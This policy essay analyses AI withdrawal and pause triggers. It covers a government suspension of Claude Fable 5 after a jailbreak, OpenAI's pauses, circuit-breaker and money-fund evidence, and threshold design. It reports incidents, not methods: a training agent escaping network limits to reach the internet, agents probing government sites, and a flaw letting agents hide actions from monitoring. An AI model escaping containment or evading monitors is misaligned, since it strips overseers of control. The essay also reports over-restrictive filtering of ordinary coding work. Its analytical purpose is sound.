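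### Effects on services built on the model

Software that called Fable 5 by name received an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Fallbacks that deployers had set up for flagged requests didn't necessarily work, because the model itself was unavailable.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained the consequences for deployers. It described the directive as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. A company whose software automatically adopted the newest model could be affected without having chosen Fable 5. The firm advised clients to find every tool that might send requests to the two models, including through other suppliers, and to work out which foreign employees could access them. Switching to Opus 4.8 kept a service running, but a client might first have to check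 its promises to customers or validate the replacement model's results.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and the damage was probably limited. If a government withdrew a model after a year, many more services would fail, and some would have no tested replacement. Deployers now have a reason to keep a second model ready and to wait before adopting a new one.

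The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. A suspension that slows this work is destabilising if attackers find the same flaws first. But Anthropic's other models remained available, so defenders may have lost less than these totals suggest.

### The conditions for its return

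On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter that the restrictions had ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

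Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days that the model had become more restrictive.

The new filter probably adds little protection against the reported technique, even if it works perfectly. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities. Programmers therefore face extra false alarms to stop Fable 5 from doing something Opus 4.8 can also do. The early access and information sharing may prove more useful because they also apply to future models.

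### A withdrawal without a published line

The directive was a response to an event, but it wasn't a threshold trigger, because nobody had published a rule beforehand for what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic couldn't have tested Fable 5 against such a rule before release, and other developers couldn't tell from the directive whether their own models were at risk. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic acknowledged the gap, writing that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

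Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on ease of use, since it seems to have needed little more than a request to fix some code. A regulator would still have to decide how to combine the ratings and what score should lead to withdrawal.

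The directive also had no graded response. Officials could have asked for a fix by a certain date, or had Anthropic send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while it investigated. The ban formally applied only to foreign nationals, but in practice it was total because Anthropic had no way to separate them from everyone else.

Anthropic also mentioned no condition for lifting the directive in its account of it. Sacks wanted a fix, which gave some indication, but nobody said publicly how good the fix had to be or who would test it. Anthropic and its customers had no way to estimate how long the suspension would last.

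This uncertainty could affect what people report. Someone who reports a bypass to the developer can expect a repair, but reporting it to the government may now cause a worldwide shutdown. A rival might welcome a shutdown, while a researcher who depends on the model might keep quiet. Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn, and the company later helped Anthropic review the findings.

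Officials have a serious argument for keeping some discretion, though, because published thresholds can cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview over cyber abilities that its formal thresholds didn't address, and most people would rather it had that freedom. Officials who learn of a new danger may also have to act before anyone can measure it. They can lift a suspension later, but the damage from a successful attack on a hospital or power grid may be irreversible.

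Suppose keeping Fable 5 offline cost its developer and users $20 million a day, and a serious jailbreak in the hands of attackers would do $500 million of damage a day. Suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance of such a jailbreak is above 4%. An official with a new report from a credible company and no time to test it could easily have put the chance higher. Once tests showed that much weaker models could do the same things, the chance might have fallen to 1%, and each further day offline would have cost more than it saved.

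On these invented numbers, the case for discretion is strongest in the first few days. It doesn't justify leaving the reasons or the conditions for return unstated for the rest of the suspension. Anthropic similarly said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene at all, because a few companies might capture the approval process, but agrees that any intervention should be predictable.

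### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused its own training after an incident, and these pauses were more limited and better explained than the Fable 5 suspension. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, perhaps partly because of the possible Critical finding on Astra.

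The cause of the second pause is clearer. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

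In its own report, OpenAI gives the network failure as the reason for the pause, and its remedies addressed that failure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. The timing suggests a link, and public pressure may also have contributed.

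| | Fable 5 suspension | OpenAI's summer pause | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Reported jailbreak | Attack on Hugging Face, and possibly Astra's test results | Agent reached the internet during training |
| Who decided | US government | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Scope | Two released models, for all users in practice | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Most work on the most capable models |
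| Public condition for lifting | A fix, with no stated standard | Stricter security requirements in place | Gap confirmed closed, and further attacks on the system by testers |
| Length | 19 days for Fable 5 | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days from the incident |

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days run from 20 September. If OpenAI decided on the wider pause on 25 September, when it became public, that part lasted only about six days. The company had said it would not resume training the model involved.

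OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, some of which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed. A short interruption therefore led staff to look for related problems, and they found several that the original incident hadn't revealed. This is good evidence of a stabilising effect, though it comes from the company itself.

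The condition for ending the pause was still fairly weak. OpenAI promised more testing but didn't say what result would be good enough, and it judged the outcome itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

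OpenAI announced that training had resumed on 23 October, 22 days after the event. Until then, a rival willing to slow down for as long as OpenAI did would have had no public sign that the pause was over.

A rule of pausing after every serious incident has the same weakness as a reporting duty, because it gives staff a reason not to find incidents. An engineer who classifies a network failure as serious may stop the work of hundreds of colleagues. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. If pauses become routine, staff may accept them as part of the job, or they may learn how to describe a problem without triggering one.

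Outsiders may also start to treat any pause as a sign that something has gone wrong. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. A company that expects outsiders to suspect it of hiding an incident has one more reason not to pause as a precaution.

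## Evidence from stock-market halts and money market funds

Developers and governments have paused or withdrawn AI models only a few times, and most of those cases had several possible causes. Financial regulators, however, have used threshold triggers for decades, and market data include prices by the second and withdrawals by the day. Researchers can therefore compare how people behaved as a threshold came closer with how they behaved when the threshold didn't exist.

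The best-known example is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. The United States adopted one in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20% in one day in October 1987. Under the current rule, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%.

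Market-wide trading halts are rare. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* lists four US halts in March 2020 and only one earlier date, in October 1997. South Korea's circuit breaker was triggered twice on 23 June 2026, according to Saxo's *Options Brief* (2026). Individual shares reach daily price limits much more often, so most of the research uses those cases.

### The magnet effect

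A halt is meant to give traders time to calm down and gather information. But a trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Her selling lowers the price and brings the halt closer, which gives other traders the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in an early model that traders may trade earlier than they otherwise would, and that this can make prices more variable.

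In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics. Their model has two groups of investors, who disagree about how much a share will eventually pay. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. As bad news arrives, an optimist can sell shares to repay her debt, but not during a halt.

Suppose an optimist has $100 of her own and borrows another $100 to hold $200 of shares. If the price more than halves while the market is closed, she can't repay. In the model, optimists therefore repay all their debt by the time trading stops, so she has to sell $100 of shares. The pessimists will buy them only at a price that reflects their gloomier view. Everyone can foresee this, so the optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold, and the price falls further and becomes more volatile.

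A 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang finds that a circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The effect is negligible when the price is far above the threshold. It generally grows as the price falls, then disappears when the price is so close that it would reach the threshold anyway. A regulator that chooses a threshold using data from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will trigger. The model probably exaggerates the effect of a short halt, though, because its market stays closed until the shares pay out.

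The published study tests the model on trades in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index, from 2013 to 2020. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey explains that the team measured the market's distance from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. This method works even when the circuit breaker doesn't fire, so it provides far more data than the halts themselves. But a market gets close to the threshold only after a large fall, and large falls bring volatility with or without a circuit breaker, so the pattern alone can't prove that the circuit breaker caused these changes.

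### Four days in China

China's circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016, after a year in which share prices soared and then crashed. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12pm, after 132 minutes of trading. The market reopened at 1:27pm, and the index reached 7% at 1:33pm. The index fell about nine times as fast after the halt as before it. On 7 January, it hit 5% at 9:42am and 7% at 9:58am, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January, after four trading days.

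The speed of the second fall on each day fits the magnet effect well. Anyone who still held shares after the first halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. But sell orders had also built up during the 15-minute halt, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared minute-by-minute futures prices on those four days with prices on the ten trading days before. They looked for jumps, sudden price moves too large to be ordinary volatility. In the main futures contract, they found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes without the circuit breaker (0.48%) and 10 in 624 minutes with it (1.6%). The average jump was also more than twice as large with the circuit breaker.

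As the index approached the 5% threshold, the chance that the price would fall in the next minute stayed around 50%, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly. But each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase relative to the average of 1.6%. In a useful comparison, Jian and colleagues found no such relationship in a period without circuit breakers when the index also fell far enough to have triggered one. However, the main result depends on only ten jumps and was not statistically significant in one of the three futures contracts they studied.

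### Studies that find no magnet

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Better data doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because the effect appears in 14 of the 21 studies that used prices from within the day and 7 of the 12 that used only daily prices. Two of the studies looked at China in 2016 and reached opposite conclusions.

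A few studies found the opposite, a mild "repellant effect" in which prices tended to move away from the limit. One possible reason is that well-informed traders hold back near a threshold to avoid triggering it. The magnet effect also shows up less often in futures than in shares. Futures traders have less reason to rush because they can still sell close substitutes during a halt. Sifat and Mohamad consider the evidence far from conclusive, partly because most studies can't show what prices would have done without the limit.

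Some traders may also want a share to reach its limit. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes large Chinese investors who bought heavily on days when a share reached its upper limit. Their buying pushed the price up faster, and the price later fell back. This is also a magnet effect, but it is caused by traders who expect to profit from the limit rather than by traders who fear it.

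A halt can also do some good, even if traders helped to bring it on. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of the four American halts in March 2020, found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed. But investors also bought more of the worst-hit shares, and the study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body with an interest in defending exchanges' safeguards, also found that the halts eased the pressure, according to Markets Media. Chen is more doubtful, and told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without a halt, because there had been no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices neared the threshold.

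### The 30% line in money market funds

Money market funds provide clearer evidence, because researchers can compare many funds at different distances from the same threshold. A prime fund takes cash from companies and savers, lends it for short periods to banks and businesses, and lets investors withdraw at any time. It can't pay everyone at once, so investors who fear a run want to withdraw before others do.

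After a run in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave prime money market funds a way to slow withdrawals. From October 2016, a fund could block withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2% on them, if less than 30% of its assets would turn into cash within a week. The SEC's chair expected this to reduce the risk of runs. Kara Stein, one of two commissioners who voted against the rule, warned that investors would rush to withdraw before a fund could use these powers.

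The threshold gives each investor a strong reason to leave early. Suppose a company has $50 million in a fund that pays 1.5% interest a year. Withdrawing ten days early costs it about $20,000 in interest, while a 2% fee would cost it $1 million. It should therefore withdraw if it thinks the chance of a fee is above about 2%, even if it has no doubts about the fund's investments.

Withdrawals also bring a fund closer to the threshold, because the fund pays them from its most liquid assets. For example, a $10 billion fund with 36% in weekly liquid assets reaches the 30% threshold after paying out about $860 million. If investors withdraw 3% of the fund each day, that takes about three days, compared with about eight for a fund that starts at 45%.

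*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers prime funds for institutional investors from 6 February to 20 March 2020. Investors withdrew $96 billion, about 30% of the money in these funds, in the last two weeks of that period. The average fund held about $9 billion, which suggests a sample of roughly 35 funds.

Before the crisis, a fund's liquid assets made no measurable difference to withdrawals. During the crisis, a fund with 6.5 percentage points less in weekly liquid assets lost an extra 0.9% of its money each day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was stronger near the threshold. For funds with less than 40% in weekly liquid assets, the same difference meant extra outflows of about 2% a day, a third more than for funds above 50%.

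Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether investors were simply leaving the funds that were shortest of cash. First, they looked at the share of assets that would turn into cash within a day. Funds also had to publish this figure, and it should matter even more to someone worried about getting paid, but no restriction depended on it. It had no significant effect on withdrawals. Second, they looked at the run of 2008, before the restrictions existed. Withdrawals then were much less sensitive to weekly liquid assets and did not speed up as funds neared 30%.

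These tests make it likely that investors were reacting to the rule. The study gives weaker evidence of how much the rule enlarged the run, because it mainly compares funds with one another. The funds also lost about 30% of their money in two weeks in 2008, when there was no such rule. The 30% threshold may therefore have affected which funds investors fled more than how much they withdrew in total.

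Only one fund in the study fell below 30%, and it didn't block withdrawals or charge a fee for them. The possibility of a restriction was enough to change investors' behaviour. The run stopped after the Federal Reserve began lending banks money to buy the funds' assets on 23 March. In 2023, the SEC removed the link between the 30% threshold and restrictions on withdrawals.

### When a price triggers a rescue

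Investors dislike halts and withdrawal fees, so expecting one makes them sell. But if they expect a regulator to rescue a troubled bank, they will pay more for its shares, and the price will be a less reliable sign of how much trouble the bank is in. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) analyses this problem for bank supervisors and for company boards, which may replace a chief executive when the share price is low.

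Suppose traders know what a bank's shares would be worth without help, but the regulator doesn't. Help would raise the value of a share by $20, and the regulator wants to give it only to banks whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $80. If traders expect the regulator to make the right decision every time, prices look like this:

| Value of a share without help | Does the bank need help? | Share price |
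|---|---|---|
| $70 | Yes | $90 |
| $75 | Yes | $95 |
| $90 | No | $90 |
| $95 | No | $95 |

A bank with a price of $90 could now be sound or in serious trouble. The regulator can't make the right decision from the price alone, although the price would have shown the bank's condition if nobody had expected a rescue.

A mechanical rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $70 without help and $90 with it, and the regulator promises to help any bank whose share price falls below $80. If traders expect help, they pay $90, but at that price the regulator doesn't help and the shares are worth only $70. If traders pay $70, the regulator helps and the shares are worth $90, so no price matches the value that results from it.

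The regulator can still use the price if its own information is reasonably good. If its inspectors can estimate a share's value to within $5, they can tell the $70 bank from the $90 bank, and the price then gives them the exact figure. If their estimates can be wrong by $15, an estimate of $80 fits both banks. An earlier version of *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, by Goldstein, Bond and Prescott, similarly found that proposals to base supervision on market prices work only if the regulator's information isn't too much worse than the market's.

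Traders may also have less reason to uncover bad news. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, model speculators who trade on what they know. Suppose a speculator learns that a bank's share, trading at $95, is worth only $70. She can make $25 by selling a borrowed share now and buying it back later. But if her selling prompts the regulator to help the bank, the share will be worth $90 and she will make only $5, which may not cover the cost of her research.

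Company takeovers provide some evidence that prices respond in this way. A low share price makes a company a more attractive target, but the price rises when investors expect a bid. Earlier studies found only a weak link between low prices and takeovers. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, separated the two effects using price changes caused by investors withdrawing from mutual funds. They found that a fall from the upper to the lower quartile of valuation raised the chance of a takeover by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 6%.

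### Which AI triggers could start a rush

The 30% rule encouraged a run because it met three conditions. Investors could see the threshold coming, those who left first were better off, and their withdrawals pushed the fund towards the threshold. AI triggers meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Trigger | Who can see it coming? | Who gains by moving first? | Does moving first bring the threshold closer? |
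|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for a single model | The developer | Usually nobody | No |
| Capability threshold for a single model | The developer, in part | Users, if they already have access | No |
| Suspension of an account for suspicious activity | The user, in part | Users with sensitive work to finish | Yes |
| Withdrawal of a model after misuse | Anyone, if the rule is public | Users and attackers | Yes, if the rule counts misuse |
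| Industry-wide freeze at a set capability | Developers, if scores are public | Developers that want a lead | Yes |

Unlike fund investors, who could check the distance to the threshold every day, AI users usually can't tell how close a model is to one, because developers keep most test results private until launch. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models would probably reach the High level in biology. But nobody outside the company could rush to use such a model before the safeguards applied, because it wasn't available until it launched with them in place.

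A rush is more plausible when people already have something to lose. The US government gave users no warning before it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. If it had published a threshold for withdrawal, and users had heard that a serious jailbreak was under review, some would probably have hurried to finish their most important work. A withdrawal rule for open-weight models would create a stronger incentive to rush, because anyone who downloads the weights in time can keep using them.

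How much users gain by rushing also depends on their alternatives, as it does in futures markets. A security team that needs abilities found only in Fable 5 has a reason to stay up all night using it, but a programmer who can easily switch to Claude Opus 4.8 does not.

Compute and capability thresholds for a single model don't meet the third condition. Selling a share lowers its price, but using a model doesn't change its test scores or the compute used to train it. A rush to use a model before new filters take effect could still be harmful, especially if attackers join in, but it wouldn't bring the filters forward. Developers are more likely to avoid a compute threshold than to rush towards it, since those that want to escape the duties will keep their models below it, much as French firms stay below 50 employees.

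Triggers based on users' behaviour are different because users who rush to avoid one restriction can set off another. For example, OpenAI can suspend a deployer's access when suspicious activity passes a set level. Suppose a security firm normally causes 50 flags a week and the limit is 300. If the firm hears that stricter filters are coming and does eight weeks of vulnerability scans in one week, it will cause about 400 flags and lose access.

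An industry-wide freeze could have the most serious magnet effect. Suppose all developers must stop when the best model scores 80 on an agreed test. The best score today is 70 and rises by two points a month, so the freeze is five months away. Developers who expect to be stuck with whatever they have when the freeze begins will want to get as far as possible before then. If they speed up progress to 2.5 points a month, the freeze arrives in four months, and safety researchers lose a month of preparation. A forecast based on progress before the rule existed would miss this acceleration, just as regulators can underestimate how often a circuit breaker will fire.

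The incentive to rush before a threshold depends on what happens when a developer reaches it. If only that developer has to stop, and its rivals can catch up, the leader has a reason to slow down instead. Developers also can't react as fast as traders, because a large training run takes months to plan and carry out, but they could still move staff and computing power within weeks. OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits would be worth watching for such a rush, since evidence from money market funds suggests that people pay closest attention to whichever number triggers the restriction. No published study appears to have measured a rush before an AI threshold.

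The self-defeating signal is a problem for AI when safeguards affect the quantity being measured. Suppose a regulator orders stronger filters for any model involved in more than ten serious incidents a month. One developer has a dangerous model and adds strong filters early to avoid the order, while another has a harmless model with no filters. Both report two incidents a month. The regulator can't tell from that number which model is dangerous, and it would be dangerous to conclude that the first developer could safely remove its filters.

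Capability tests mostly avoid this problem if testers use a version of the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI's policy requires. The score then measures what the model can do, regardless of any planned protection. Safeguards do affect incident counts, much as an expected intervention affects share prices, so a regulator that relies on these counts needs some independent knowledge of the model without its filters.

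## How triggers can be designed to limit side effects

A threshold can lead developers to shrink a model, skip a safety fix, hide their work or rush to finish it before a rule takes effect. Better design can reduce each of these side effects, but it usually brings more false alarms, more paperwork or less certainty about what a rule will require.

### Duties that rise in steps

In the notch model, a single $10 million jump in costs leads developers to scale back training runs that would use between 1 and 1.4 times the threshold amount of compute. If lawmakers split the same duties into four steps of $2.5 million each, at one, two, four and eight times the original threshold, developers scale back only runs that would use between 1 and 1.19 times the compute at one of the steps. The largest cut to a planned run falls from 29% to 16%.

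However, the four steps give developers four places to hold back. If developers' preferred amounts were spread evenly across the doublings, twice as many developers would hold back as before, but their combined loss would halve because small cuts cause so little loss. A developer just below a step and considering a small safety fix would have $2.5 million at stake instead of $10 million.

Each step also has to be defined before a model reaches it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of protections, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had set only high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4, not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.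 OpenAI had a similar gap at its Critical level.

### More than one signal

A regulator can also combine several tests. Take the earlier example of a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, when 200 models out of 1,000 are dangerous. If the tests make their mistakes independently, different ways of combining them give these results:

| Safeguards apply if a model is flagged by | Dangerous models caught, of 200 | Harmless models flagged, of 800 |
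|---|---|---|
| A single test | 160 | 80 |
| Either of two tests | 192 | 152 |
| Both of two tests | 128 | 8 |
| At least two of three tests | 179 | 22 |

Requiring two flags out of three produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed dangers than a single test, but the developer has to run three tests. The advantage shrinks if all three have the same blind spot, as three sets of biology questions probably do. A shared blind spot is less likely with a biology test, a count of training compute and a trial with real novices. A combined rule is also harder to evade, because a developer that games one measure can still be caught by the other two.

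### Rules that lead firms to exclude themselves

A regulator usually knows less about a model than its provider does. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a rule could lead non-compliant providers to choose to stay out of the market and compliant ones to choose to enter. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter and chooses a licence that limits its earnings based on its test results.

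Suppose the fee is $9 million. The regulator sends the model 100 secret dangerous requests and lets the provider earn up to $100,000 for each one the model handles safely. A provider whose model handles 95% safely expects to earn $9.5 million, so it enters. One whose model handles 80% safely expects to earn $8 million. It might get lucky on a particular test, but it would lose money on average, so it stays out without the regulator having to prove that its model is unsafe.

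Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. "Closed" means the set includes results on its boundary. "Convex" means any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

Checklists often break the second condition. Suppose a model must handle more than 90% of requests safely in both biology and cybersecurity. One model scores 88% in biology and 100% in cybersecurity, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to either model at random scores 94% in both subjects and passes, without improving either model.

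The regulator can stop this by requiring an average above 95% across the two subjects. But that rule would also shut out an honest provider whose single model scores 94% in both. The regulator can't distinguish this provider from the one that mixes two failing models using the results alone. Companies already route requests between models, so the problem is realistic.

Singh and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic and real-world data, using rules on fairness and rules against models that rely on spurious features, such as the background of a photo. These rules are much simpler than one about catastrophic risk. The scheme also assumes that a provider knows how good its model is and wants to maximise its expected earnings from selling access. It would do little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

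### Separate conditions for lifting a response

If a response starts and ends at the same threshold, small measurement errors can repeatedly switch it on and off. Suppose the threshold is 80 and a model with a true score of 78 is tested every month, with a standard deviation of three points in the results. About a quarter of the results will reach 80 by chance, so the safeguards will switch on or off about four times a year, and deployers will have to keep adapting their products.

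The regulator could instead lift the safeguards only after a score below 74. They would then switch on or off once or twice a year. But they would be in force about 73% of the time, compared with 25% under the single threshold, even though the model never needed them. A gap between the thresholds for imposing and lifting safeguards makes most sense when switching is burdensome and the safeguards themselves are not.

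This works for quantities that can fall, such as the number of incidents a month. A finished model rarely becomes less capable, so the condition for lifting a pause triggered by a capability threshold has to concern the safeguards. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes such a scheme. A developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work when they learn of the failure. The developers analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. In the weakest of the scheme's four versions, the pause is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

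Knowing in advance what would end the Fable 5 suspension would have helped Anthropic's customers plan. Setting a clear condition for ending an industry-wide freeze might also reduce the magnet effect before it, because developers would have less reason to fear being stuck indefinitely with the models they already had. However, a condition that is too strict could keep a harmless model offline for months, and a vague one leaves the decision to whoever interprets it.

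### How large a safety buffer should be

A safety buffer makes a trigger fire before a model becomes dangerous. Its size depends on how many months capability takes to double (d), how many months pass between tests (e), and how many months it takes to put safeguards in place (s).

In the worst case, a developer's best model passes the trigger level the day after a test. The developer finds out e months later and then needs s months to build the safeguards. Capability doubles (e + s)/d times in that period, so the trigger has to be that many doublings below the danger level:

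trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^((e + s)/d).

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If capability doubles every four months, and e and s are both three months, the buffer is 1.5 doublings and the trigger should be at about 14 hours. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. At that pace the buffer is just over two doublings, and the trigger should be at about 10 hours.

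The price is that the trigger also fires for models that aren't dangerous. Suppose developers produce 30 models a year, spread evenly over the four doublings from 5 to 80 hours. Seven or eight of them are above 40 hours, and the buffer adds these false alarms:

| Doubling time | Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Trigger level | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 3 | 14 hours | 11 |
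| 89 days | 3 | 3 | 10 hours | 15 |
| 4 months | 1 | 3 | 20 hours | 7 or 8 |
| 4 months | 3 | 0 (already built) | 24 hours | 6 |
| 4 months | 1 | 0 (already built) | 34 hours | 2 |

Developers can set a later trigger if they test more often or have safeguards ready in advance, like those Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4. Doing both removes most of the false alarms.

False alarms cost some developers more than others. A company at the frontier will soon need the safeguards anyway, so it only pays for them a few months early. A smaller developer whose models never get beyond 20 hours would pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

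The formula also depends on a forecast of d, which could easily be wrong. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If similar help halved the doubling time from four months to two, the trigger would have to drop from 14 hours to 5. If a company left it at 14, its model could already be at the danger level by the time a test showed it had passed the trigger, with three months of work on safeguards still to do.

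The buffer also needs to be larger when tests are imprecise. If a test can understate by a third the length of task a model can handle, the 14-hour trigger has to be lowered to about nine hours.

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) applies the same idea to models that speed up AI research. Davidson wants companies to start measuring early warning signs immediately and to pause if they see one, unless they already have the protections needed for the full danger. He presents this as a rough research note and is cautious about its conclusions.

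### Forecasts of the next risk tier

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have to produce some of the information needed for this calculation. For each systemic risk, a developer defines tiers, mainly by capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and has to explain its assumptions.

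A forecast that gives a distribution of dates is much more useful than one that gives a single date. Suppose a developer sees a 50% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and a 10% chance of reaching it within six months. If the safeguards take six months to build, the developer has a 10% chance of being late even if it starts today. A developer that looks only at the one-year estimate may think it can wait six months before starting.

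The forecast could reduce the scramble after an unexpected test result, but a developer that wants to postpone spending has a reason to predict a late date. A regulator can check the forecast afterwards, though reaching the threshold early once proves little, since an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Over many forecasts, it would be easier to spot a developer whose predictions nearly always miss in the same direction.

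### Lines that move

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold and that regulators be able to act on the revisions quickly. Under the proposal, the threshold would act as a ceiling on training. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

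Al Ramiah and colleagues would use a broad set of capability tests to guide the panel that adjusts the compute threshold. When a model matches an earlier model's performance with less compute, the panel can lower the threshold. For example, if developers can do with 4 × 10^24 FLOP what previously took 10^25, a threshold of 10^25 should fall to 4 × 10^24. They reject capability tests as the main trigger because the tests can miss unknown dangers, but consider them good enough for this adjustment if regulators add a substantial safety margin.

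A moving threshold makes planning harder. A developer could legally start a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and find that the threshold has dropped below that level before the run ends. Regulators could avoid this by applying the threshold in force when the run started. Secrecy would be harder to deal with, because a developer that publishes a more efficient training method helps to lower its own threshold, which gives it a reason to keep the method to itself.

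### Lines around companies

A company-based trigger applies to a developer once its revenue or research spending passes some level, and covers all of its frontier work, so the developer gains nothing by keeping one model just below a compute threshold. The trigger can also cover distilled models, models that think for longer when answering, and models the developer never releases.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a law that would apply only to frontier companies and require a risk assessment whenever one of them starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

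A small company with a dangerous model could escape a revenue-based rule, and a large company might face duties for a harmless one. The rule also creates a new notch. Under California's $500 million revenue test, a developer with $499 million could face heavier duties after selling another $2 million of software, even if its models hadn't changed. It could try to divide itself into smaller companies, which is why California counts the revenue of affiliates. But reorganising a company is much harder than shrinking a training run, so avoidance should be less common.

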